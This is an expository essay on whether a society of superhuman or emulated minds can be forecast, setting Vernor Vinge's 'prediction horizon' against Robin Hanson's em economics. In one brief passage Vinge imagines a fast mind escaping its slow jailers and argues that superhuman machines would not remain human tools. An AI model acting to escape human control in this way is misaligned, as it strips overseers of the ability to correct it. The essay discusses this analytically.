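# Whether societies of superhuman minds can be forecast

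## What is being forecast, and what would count as a forecast

Since the 1980s, writers on the future have disagreed over whether anyone alive now can say what a society of superhuman minds would be like. Two Americans did much to shape the debate. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science-fiction novelist and mathematics professor, held that people today can neither foresee the future after such minds exist nor write fiction about it. He traced this view to an editor's refusal of one of his story ideas. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds that ordinary social science can describe at least one such society, a world of human minds copied onto computers.

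Hanson and Vinge debated this question in 1998. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and that Vinge replied to the thirteen who did. Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Several of the definitions below come from that exchange.

### The minds in question

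A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. An emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In Hanson's account, engineers would make one by scanning a brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a model that processes signals according to them. People could talk with the emulation and persuade it to do a job.

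Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches the outputs of the thing modelled, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for forecasting because Hanson's forecasts require ems to keep behaving like people in circumstances that no person has ever been in, and the diary model fails in unfamiliar circumstances.

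Nobody has made a human em. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that by late 2025 there were complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method could record more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, in any species. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for a new model of the human brain, and questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even if the project succeeds, its model will be an emulation in the strict sense only if it reproduces the causes of brain activity as well as the recorded activity.

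Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, sorted minds differently, by how they exceed ours. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-quality mind that runs much faster than a human one. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that one week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. Strong superhumanity is a mind better than human in quality, not only in speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he guessed that such minds might exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech allows, and that selves might copy and merge their parts, growing or shrinking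 to suit the problem at hand.

In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, Vinge (1998) wrote that uploading (moving a mind from brain to computer, the process that would create ems) "in its most conservative form" yields only weak superhumanity, although outsiders would still see superhumanity of a kind. So he and Hanson were not quite forecasting the same society. Hanson's ems stay near the range of human variation and differ from us mainly in speed, number and circumstances. Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world to come start from strong superhumanity, and some of his routes to it, such as biological improvement of the human intellect, involve no digital mind at all. A reader could accept Hanson on ems and Vinge on whatever comes after them. The border between the two cases is not sharp, however, since an em can already make a complete copy of itself, which no human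 can do.

### Which singularity

Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and described it as "a point where our old models must be discarded". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge liked the term because in mathematics and general relativity it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and physicists need a more complicated one. In his 1998 replies to the commenters, he insisted that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

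Other people have used the word for other things. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist who had written a book on the subject, reported in 1998 that the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg had found three meanings in circulation:

- **Transcension:** people augment or upload themselves and become something completely different and unknowable.
- **Inflexion point:** the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off.
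- **Wall, or prediction horizon:** a date arrives after which we can predict or understand little of what goes on, because it has become too strange.

A decade later, the list had grown to nine meanings of "singularity" in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One was infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg thought few if any people believed in. He also observed that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of the meanings. According to the introductory reference AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much.

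In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the field into three schools of thought by argument rather than by definition, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date new technologies with fair precision. |
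| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly. |

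Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI is making a forecast that the event horizon school considers impossible. That person is also assuming slower progress than an intelligence explosion would produce. Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon and called that the original meaning of "singularity". This reflects Vinge's emphasis, but in his 1993 essay Vinge also argues from the trend in computer hardware and from runaway self-improvement, so he belongs partly to all three schools.

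The meaning at issue here is the prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which people can predict little or nothing useful. It is independent of the other meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commenters, noted that superintelligence might arrive, and change might become extremely steep, without the future becoming unpredictable. He also explained that calling the future unpredictable means that nobody now could have knowledge of the later world, which is a much stronger claim than that we happen to have little.

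Vinge made a strong claim and a mild one. The strong claim is that the world after superhuman minds is unknowable to us now. The mild claim, his 1998 restatement, is that progress after superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the mild claim, so the dispute is over the strong one. Vinge called the mild claim very credible but wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong one. His view had changed little by 2008, when, in an interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

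A horizon also depends on where the observer stands. In the same interview, Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that participants would find the transition smooth and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge (1998), in another *Singularity* message, granted that a person who became more than human would see a horizon, which would presumably recede as the person advanced. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person exists before and after the transition, and he was not sure of that. Here, the forecaster is an ordinary human being today, with no prospect of enhancement.

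### What makes a statement a forecast

The physicist Michael Nielsen, also commenting in 1998, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He defined a future as predictable to the extent that we do not give all possibilities equal probability, so a prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure who would win, but the evidence justified a very high probability for Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. If a question has four possible answers, someone who knows nothing about it should give each one 25 percent. Someone with grounds for saying 70, 10, 10 and 10 has a forecast, even though the most likely answer will be wrong three times in ten. Ruling out an answer also counts, and Nielsen expected physics to rule out a fair number. He thought that even a dominant AI would very probably be unable to send signals faster than light.

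This definition is easy to satisfy. A prediction that superhuman minds will not travel faster than light satisfies it, but doesn't help anyone who wants to know about wages. The strong claim is therefore rather easy to refute if read literally, and a fairer test is how far from equal odds we can get on questions that matter to us. The answer will depend somewhat on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, since equal odds over two population ranges and equal odds over ten are different beliefs. Uneven odds count as a forecast under Nielsen's definition even if they are badly wrong, and only a track record can show whether the forecaster is any good.

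Forecasts also differ in what they take for granted. An unconditional forecast states what will happen. Vinge made one in 1993 when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A conditional forecast states what would follow if some assumption, such as cheap emulations, came true. Most of what Hanson says about ems is conditional. He does also guess that they will arrive within about a century, but a reader can throw out that guess and keep everything else. The two kinds fit together by a standard rule of probability:

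P(outcome) = P(ems) × P(outcome, given ems) + P(no ems) × P(outcome, given no ems)

If cheap ems have a 10 percent chance of arriving, and would have an 80 percent chance of causing some outcome if they did, the em route adds 8 percentage points to that outcome's overall probability. A neuroscientist who thinks brains are too hard to copy is disputing the 10 percent, while an economist who thinks Hanson has misjudged the labour market is disputing the 80 percent. Vinge's strong claim, applied to this case, is also an objection to the 80 percent, because it implies that we would have no grounds for any particular number even if we granted that the superhuman minds exist. If the condition in a conditional forecast never comes true, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

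One might try to forecast at least four things about a society of other minds, and skill at forecasting one does not guarantee skill at the others.

**The choices of one mind.** Yudkowsky's example for the event horizon school was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level.

Someone who cannot predict a smarter agent's choices may still be able to predict something about their results. This is usually called Vingean uncertainty. For example, a poor player who cannot predict any of a machine's moves can still sensibly bet that it will beat him.

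Some forecasts are about aggregate patterns, such as population and prices. An economist can expect higher petrol prices to reduce driving without knowing which drivers will stay at home. Most of Hanson's forecasts are of this type.

**What life is like from the inside.** Bostrom accepted that we might know a future in the abstract and still be unable to imagine living in it, but he did not think this would stop us from predicting much of what its inhabitants do. The lives of ems, who would remember having been human, are the easiest to imagine, and those of strongly superhuman minds whose selves divide and merge are the hardest.

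Taken literally, the strong claim rules out all four. However, the Deep Blue argument applies directly only to the choices of one mind. Extending it to results, prices or populations requires a further reason to think that if we can't predict the moves, we can't predict anything else.

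## Vinge's claim that the future after superhuman minds cannot be written

Vinge first ran into the problem as a teenager. In a note in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. Scientists in the story would try the device on chimpanzees before trying it on the hero. He told the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published it in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!" Vinge expected it to make him famous, after which he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero".

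Campbell turned the important story down. "You can't write this story," he told Vinge. "Neither can anyone else."

Norman Simmons, the hero of Vinge's chimpanzee story, has roughly human intelligence and a wireless link to the American government's main database. Vinge shows the link by interrupting Norman's thoughts with passages of reference text. When Norman passes an army transport, its model number, load limit and engine specification fill his mind until he shakes his head to stop them. He has access to billions of facts but otherwise thinks like a frightened boy who loves adventure books. An author with a good library could write Norman, but a hero who reasoned better than any human being would be harder to write because the author would have to supply the reasoning.

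The 2005 web note *YouCannotWriteThatStory* takes Campbell to have believed that nobody can describe superhuman thinking in terms humans understand, but suggests he may have meant only that Vinge couldn't sell such a story, at least not to him. The note also mentions that a character far more capable than everyone else tends to wreck the plot. If Campbell was thinking of sales or plotting, his refusal has no bearing on forecasting, although Vinge took it as a discovery about the future.

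### From one story to the whole future

*True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998) quotes several lines from Vinge's 1987 collection of the same name. Vinge wrote that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and "found [himself] precipitated over an abyss". He thought that writers faced this whenever they considered the creation of intelligences greater than their own, and that the best they could do was "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge". He had tried this himself in the title novella, first published in 1981, in which a hacker called Mr. Slippery gains enormous mental powers. Vinge calls the man's former self "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become", which shows the reader how big the new mind is but not what it thinks.

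Vinge thought of the word "singularity" in 1982, at a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where he sat on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and other novelists. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will pass through a change we can't see into, just as we can't see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He believed this prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, and he advised that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

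The column makes a claim about the world and cites the discomfort of novelists as an early sign of it. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, Vinge gave a reason for the claim that does not depend on anything about novels. He said that after human-equivalent machines, "the creative impetus would not be from us", and so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

He later explained the black hole comparison in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*. General relativity lets only a few types of information out of a black hole, he said, and the world after superhuman intelligence seemed to him a social or technological example of the same thing. If the comparison holds, quite a lot about that world could still be forecast. Astronomers can't see inside a black hole, but they can measure its mass from outside and work out the orbits of the stars around it.

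Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set some 50 million years after the book it follows. A few people emerge from stasis fields, inside which no time passes, to find the rest of humanity gone, and they argue about where it went. Vinge describes the world before and after the disappearance, but gives only the characters' guesses about what happened in between.

### The argument of 1993

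Vinge first made the full argument in March 1993, in a paper he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Its several steps do not all support the same conclusion.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman minds might come about. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely joined to their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but noted that all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, so a single disappointment could rule out most of them. If individual neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off before anything woke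 up. He did not think governments could block the routes. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

The next step in Vinge's argument is acceleration, which he borrowed from the statistician I. J. Good. Good had written in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought Good had understood this runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

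Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds to the step from animals to humans. Animals solve new problems at about the speed of natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads and, by his estimate, solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds running on faster hardware would speed up these trials again, and he concluded that the new era would differ from our past as radically as we differ from the lower animals.

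This comparison is about speed, which does make forecasting harder. If progress ran a thousand times faster than now, forecasting ten years ahead would be like forecasting ten thousand years ahead at the present pace, which nobody does with any confidence. But speed alone would not make the changes unintelligible. A patient reader might still be able to follow a long enough account of those ten years.

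Vinge's dog example counters the reply that a patient reader could eventually understand a superhuman mind's ideas. He suspected that a thousand years of living at high speed would give a dog's mind no human insight. If so, some insights are out of reach for a mind of a given design, however long it has. Human minds also have a particular design, so a strongly superhuman mind might have ideas that no amount of human study would reach. Vinge posed the dog example as a question and left readers to work out the rest. The argument depends on the step from dogs to people, which is open to doubt because people may have crossed some threshold of general understanding that dogs have not. Hanson gave roughly this answer to a similar comparison Vinge made with goldfish. In the symposium paper, though not in the version published that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge added in parentheses that a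 dog mind "cleverly rewired" before being sped up might turn out differently. That exception could apply to people with enhanced minds, but it doesn't help an ordinary forecaster.

Vinge's last step concerns what a self is. If strongly superhuman minds can copy and merge their parts, as he expected, the boundaries between selves blur. Even somebody who simply wanted to live for ever would run into trouble of this kind, he thought. A mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would at last have little fellow-feeling for the person it began as. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds with only thin connections between them. Novels assume much the same, since a reader has to be able to tell one character from another and recognise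 each of them fifty pages later. (So does most economics, which counts agents.)

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the consequences. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, had once set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future. Now they saw "an opaque wall across the future", so near that it ruled out stories about galactic empires and then even interplanetary ones. He expected workers in other creative fields to face the same problem later, and said he had heard thoughtful comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

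This is weak evidence. Vinge was reporting the feelings of a small profession, to which he belonged, and he did not say how many of his colleagues shared them. Ordinary fast progress could also explain some of what they felt, without any superhuman mind in prospect. He told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s he could easily have ideas that then took 20 or 30 years to come true, but that he now found it very hard to keep up.

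### Ways round the wall

Vinge kept writing about the far future, but only by using devices to avoid depicting the world after the singularity, and he discussed them openly. One was the nuclear war in his *Omni* column. Twenty years later he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003) that a big enough disaster remained an obvious solution, because it leaves a mixture of technologies that an author can describe. Another was to skip over the singularity, as in *Marooned in Realtime*. He said in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* that the singularity is present in *The Peace War* (1984) but "far offstage".

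His most elaborate device is the setting of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its companion novels. Vinge divided the galaxy into Zones of Thought, regions where the laws of nature permit different degrees of intelligence. Even human-level minds cannot work in the Unthinking Depths. The Slow Zone allows human-level minds but no travel faster than light, and the next region outward allows such travel but no superhuman minds. Superhuman minds can exist only beyond that region. He told Lightspeed that this was "a magical assumption" he had made to get around the limits that the singularity imposed on writers. It let him put several kinds of story in one universe that he would otherwise have had to set one after another in time.

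The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place about 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, among people whose computers have never become sentient. In his 1998 replies to the commenters, Vinge said his Slow Zone stories assume a civilisation whose technical progress stops within a few hundred years and whose people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

All of these devices preserve a human point of view. Vinge told Blaschke that in much hard science fiction, readers can see the author adding something to hold superhuman minds back or keep them out of the way, so that the story can still have "human-size characters". A few writers have gone further, and Vinge thought the most courageous attempt was *Accelerando*, in which Charles Stross follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. But Vinge told Lightspeed that Stross himself said that by the last decades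 of the story, he was no longer seriously claiming the real future would be like the one he described.

Vinge did the same in his work as a futurist. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, invited him to speak in 2007, but a singularity makes such thinking impractical. According to the foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?*, he still held that what came after a singularity was unknowable. So he talked about futures in which it never comes, much as a novelist might use a nuclear war to prevent it.

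### From the novelist to the analyst

Does the novelist's failure tell an analyst anything? If a character makes a brilliant remark, the novelist has to write it, and if she has a motive, the novelist has to make readers feel it. Authors can fake some of this by spending a month on a reply that a character makes in a second, or by working out a crime's solution before the detective starts. These tricks let an author write weak superhumanity, where the mind is only faster than ours. They fail when the author could not produce the thought in any amount of time, and Campbell's "neither can anyone else" is persuasive in that case.

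An analyst may not need to follow the thoughts of superhuman minds to forecast their society. A caterer can estimate how many sandwiches the delegates at a physics conference will eat without understanding the talks. Most of what people want to know about a future society may be predictable in the same way, including how many minds it contains, what they compete for and how much energy they use.

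Novelists also have to entertain their readers. Vinge complained to Blaschke that post-human empires were hard to write about because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". A true account of such an empire might bore or baffle every reader yet still be useful to a planner. Some of the difficulty writers felt was therefore in entertaining people rather than in forecasting.

Vinge's own work is good evidence that it is possible to write about such minds in the aggregate. With his 1998 replies he included a 1996 essay on evolution, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", which he jokingly introduced as one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds form to work on very complex problems and break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, when a task requires moving around or when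 communication is limited. Minds that lose in competition are absorbed and go on contributing, as happens with business firms and with bacteria, which trade genes. Without characters or dialogue, the essay makes a claim about when to expect large minds and when to expect small ones, using reasoning close to an economist's about the size of firms. Vinge offered it as a scenario and gave it no probability, so it is not yet a forecast, but Campbell's objection does not apply to it.

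Vinge also suggested that one mark of the world after the singularity might be that any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and someone could objectively measure its success. After Nielsen offered counterexamples in 1998, Vinge agreed that some clear goals would stay out of reach. The guess was too strong, but two people without superhuman minds had proposed and corrected a claim about what such minds could do.

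Vinge's inference still has some merit. The caterer can plan for the physicists only because they need to eat. Every aggregate forecast likewise takes some facts about the agents and their surroundings as fixed, and superhuman inventors might change any fact that isn't a law of nature. This supports Vinge's remark about the creative impetus. If energy use depends on an invention that no human could think of, a human analyst cannot forecast it and faces the same problem as the novelist. Wants raise a similar problem, because nobody has observed what strongly superhuman minds want.

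So the novelist's difficulty applies to some forecasts but not to others. We can't forecast what a strongly superhuman mind will think of, or anything that depends on the details of its ideas. But the difficulty does not rule out forecasts based on limits that bind every mind, or forecasts about minds so similar to ours that we already know a good deal about what they want. Ems, which Hanson went on to describe, would be that similar, at least at first, so Vinge's argument from fiction is weakest for them. It is strongest for the strongly superhuman minds that he cared about most.

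### What Vinge gave up in 1998, and what he kept

Hanson organised the 1998 debate because he found that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. His 34 invitations went well beyond enthusiasts. His list of invitees includes the physicist Freeman Dyson, Good, and Gunther Stent, a biologist who had argued that progress was coming to an end. None of them commented, and neither did the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian. The thirteen who did, including Hanson, were largely novelists and futurists.

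People had once mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but Vinge noticed that the most frequent criticism was now of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He replied by reducing his position to two points: creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring the "qualitatively less understandable" forms of progress described in the mild claim.

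This is a much weaker claim than the one in the *Omni* column. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it allows for partial understanding. It also describes progress, meaning new technology and discovery, not wages, population or law. A person could accept both points and still try to forecast all three.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind can understand higher ones in a general way. He still leaned towards the strong version of his claim, but wrote that a more level-headed view of superhumanity, something like Hanson's, had become more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

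Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. Vinge conceded that a superhuman mind might be built the same way, with a vast number of lower-level processes feeding into a top-level agent that "might not appear to be much deeper than a human". The whole mind would be more creative and competent than any person, but it might feel to itself like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

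If that is right, Campbell was partly wrong. An author could write the agent at the top, whose thoughts would be on a human scale, and would be unable to explain only where its hunches came from. Vinge came close to this in 1966 with a chimpanzee who finds answers in his head that he did not work out. This would help an analyst less than an author. A shallow self at the top might make the creature's stated aims easier to follow, but its inventions would still come from hidden processes beneath that self.

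Vinge made these concessions without settling on a new position. After the symposium, he returned to something like his strongest wording, which he had used in a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions.

| Year | Source | Vinge's description of what comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Vinge in *Omni* | "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1995 | Elon University, from *Wired* | "completely unknowable" |
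| 1998 | Vinge, replies to commenters | "qualitatively less understandable" |
| 2003 | Blaschke, interview | "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" |

In the 2003 interview he said that his opinions had not changed substantially since the early 1980s. Two years later, in a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) returned to the milder wording, "intrinsically less knowable/predictable". He advised the audience to distrust trend extrapolations and single grand projections and to work out several credible scenarios, though he admitted that these would not cover every surprise. He also speculated about software after the singularity, under the heading "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management", but warned that this went beyond futurology into fantasy. He seems to have believed the strong claim but thought he could defend only the mild one.

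Hanson wrote in the open discussion that Vinge's defence had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson also granted that higher technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from ours. Given how Vinge talked in 2003, Hanson may have read him too generously.

Hanson thought the central disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, they may create superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected such minds within decades, and the unimaginable world within a few years of them. Hanson read his argument as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors doing the work get faster, and complained that Vinge had not said how to measure progress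 or how strongly faster processors would affect it. Vinge allowed that the transition might be slow, and hoped it would be, since he thought a slow one much safer. He said that speculation about superhumans would then be a matter of life and death. A slow transition would also leave a period, perhaps a long one, in which digital minds exist and still resemble us, and Hanson's forecasts are about such a period.

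## Hanson's claim that ordinary social science still applies

Hanson had already described such a period in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), four years before the debate. He agreed that the future is hard to predict. So much else may change before people settle in space, he wrote, that nobody can say with much confidence what space travel will mean for an ordinary person. But he thought uploads, his word then for ems, were an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog". Their arrival would have clear consequences whatever the world was like beforehand, because the main ones follow from the single fact that a mind on a computer is easy to copy.

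Hanson developed the idea in later essays and then in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He complained there that the few writers who had considered how ems would live mostly described a heaven or a hell, or tried to invent new social sciences, and he set out to use the existing ones instead.

### One new technology and the standard theories

Hanson assumes a single disruptive technology, cheap ems, and keeps everything else as unchanged as possible. He then applies the standard results of each academic discipline in turn, starting with physics and electrical engineering, which rest mostly on theory, then economics and business, and finally sociology and psychology. In a talk with the same title as his book, *The Age of Em*, he said that when a topic gets hard and complicated he just moves on to the next one. He calls the result a baseline scenario, a simple case from which other people can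 work out variations, and he expects the real future to be stranger.

In Hanson's scenario, the minds stay human because engineers would copy them without being able to redesign them. He compares this to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the program well enough to rewrite it can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the program unchanged. Engineers would move human minds the same way, knowing how each type of brain cell handles signals but not how the cells together produce a thought. They could switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but they could do little to edit it. Hanson said in the talk that they would have no idea how to combine one person's music with another person's Christmas memories. Most of what psychologists and economists have learned about people would therefore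 apply to ems, which makes forecasting easier.

Hanson is open about his other simplifying assumptions. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, he explains that he describes the new era once its inhabitants have settled into it and leaves out the transition, which is harder to predict. He assumes many competing buyers and sellers and not much regulation. He also assumes that customs will continue even where nobody knows the reason for them, so ems will swear because people do. He calls this approach looking for the keys under the lamppost, after the old joke about a man who looks there because the light is better, not because he dropped them there. The same worry applies here, since Hanson assumes light regulation largely because it makes the analysis possible.

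Some of Hanson's conclusions are much better supported than others because they follow by arithmetic once a reader accepts his assumptions about how fast ems run and how fast their economy grows. A typical em, in his scenario, runs at about a thousand times human speed. If it has a robot body, that body must move proportionally faster to feel natural, and Hanson shrinks it by the same factor, to about two millimetres tall. An hour's flight would feel like six weeks to this em, so ems crowd into a few dense cities. They also stay on Earth, because if a trip to Mars takes a year and the economy doubles every month, money left at home grows about 4,000-fold before the ship lands.

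Hanson's psychological predictions are less secure. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson cites research finding that mental performance drops by about 0.1 percent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 percent a minute during rest. He infers that many em tasks will take about an hour, which should hold if ems tire as we do. He also expects ems to be religious, because religion goes with productivity among people today. But that link might depend on present-day churches, families and employers, which a brain scan would not copy. Hanson calls predictions of this kind weak. The reviewer liked the book very much but found its level of detail weird, and mentioned its two pages on the swear words of the future.

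### The reply to people who think it impossible

Hanson wrote the book partly to answer a view close to Vinge's, that we cannot foresee social changes that break with current trends. "As a social scientist, such views seem very wrong to me," he writes. He reports that many people hold this view, though they grant that we might just manage to extend the trends or guess which technologies will appear. Some of them appeal to free will, others think social systems are inherently unpredictable, and others believe the vague glimpses in science fiction are the best anyone can do.

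His main argument is that forecasters can use theory as historians do. Scholars often tell him that we can study the past because it left documents and buildings, whereas the future has left nothing. He told Fitch that historians also use a great deal of theory to fill the gaps between documents. A forecaster does the same, but has less evidence and relies on stated assumptions instead. For example, an economist who knows only that a medieval town lost half its workers to plague would guess that wages rose there afterwards, even though the survivors had free will.

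In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that economists often make insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations, though he admitted that his own theory was harder to test than one in physics. The book also cites past forecasts that came true. He thinks technologists overlook this because their training teaches them that social scientists make things up. He remembers hearing this as a physics student.

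Hanson's long, detailed scenario is a good reply to anyone who says that social science has nothing to offer on the subject, and a weaker reply to someone who says that social science will get it wrong. The scenario shows that the theories yield conclusions about ems, but they would yield just as many if they did not apply. Nobody can check the conclusions against a real em society, so a sceptic has to examine the reasoning. The argument about wages is the best place to start, since it is short and uses economics that few people dispute.

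### Wages

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether there are copies of herself around. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she will agree if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover its computer and some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that level, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its earnings.

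So she agrees, and the same reasoning applies to the next copy. Each new lawyer lowers the price of legal work a little. Copying stops only when the wage falls to the lowest that any such upload will accept. This takes only a few willing uploads, as long as there are enough of them that they can't form a cartel. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has gone up, and copies of one woman make up a large share of the profession.

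A textbook formula shows how much copying a given fall in wages would need. Let Y be output, K the stock of capital such as buildings and machines, and L the amount of labour:

Y = K^a L^(1−a)

With a = 1/3, workers receive two-thirds of income, which is about the share Hanson gives for rich countries. In a competitive market, firms hire until the wage w equals what one more worker would add to output:

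w = (1−a) K^a L^(−a) = (2/3) K^(1/3) L^(−1/3)

If K is fixed, the wage varies as L^(−1/3), so eight times as much labour halves it. If workers earn 60,000 dollars a year and an em costs 10,000 to run, firms gain by adding copies until the wage falls to 10,000, a sixth of its old level. That takes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the labour, though not necessarily 216 times as many workers, since a fast em does the work of many. Total output rises 36-fold. The owners of capital receive 36 times as much from the same buildings and machines, while workers as a group receive 36 times as much for 216 times the labour.

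Holding capital fixed matters less than it appears to. Owners who were earning 36 times their old return would surely build more, and in this formula doubling K raises the wage by 26 percent. But a wage above 10,000 dollars makes copying profitable again, so firms would add workers until labour reached 432 times its original amount and the wage returned to 10,000 dollars. More capital therefore means more workers but not a higher wage, because the model assumes that anybody can always make another equally good worker for 10,000 dollars a year. In the same way, competition moves the price of a chair towards the cost of making one, however high the demand.

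Machines have mostly raised wages for two centuries, but Hanson's 2008 essay argues that ems would be different. It pictures the tasks in an economy as land of varying height and machines as a rising sea. When the sea covers one task, the dry ones become more valuable. Mass production of cars was bad for saddle makers but good for machinists and car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But ems resemble us so closely that one able to do a single human job better or more cheaply can probably do most of them. The sea would then cover a wide plateau at once and leave only a few peaks, such as jobs for rich customers who insist on being served by a human.

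Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage must cover the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. The share of training can be tiny. If it costs a million dollars to train a surgeon and a firm makes 10,000 copies of her, training adds 100 dollars a copy. This helps explain one of the book's odder claims, that manual and professional ems would earn about the same.

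The result also assumes that copies work as well as the original, that customers accept them, and that people with the right skills are willing to be copied. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that no standard theory predicts who these people would be.

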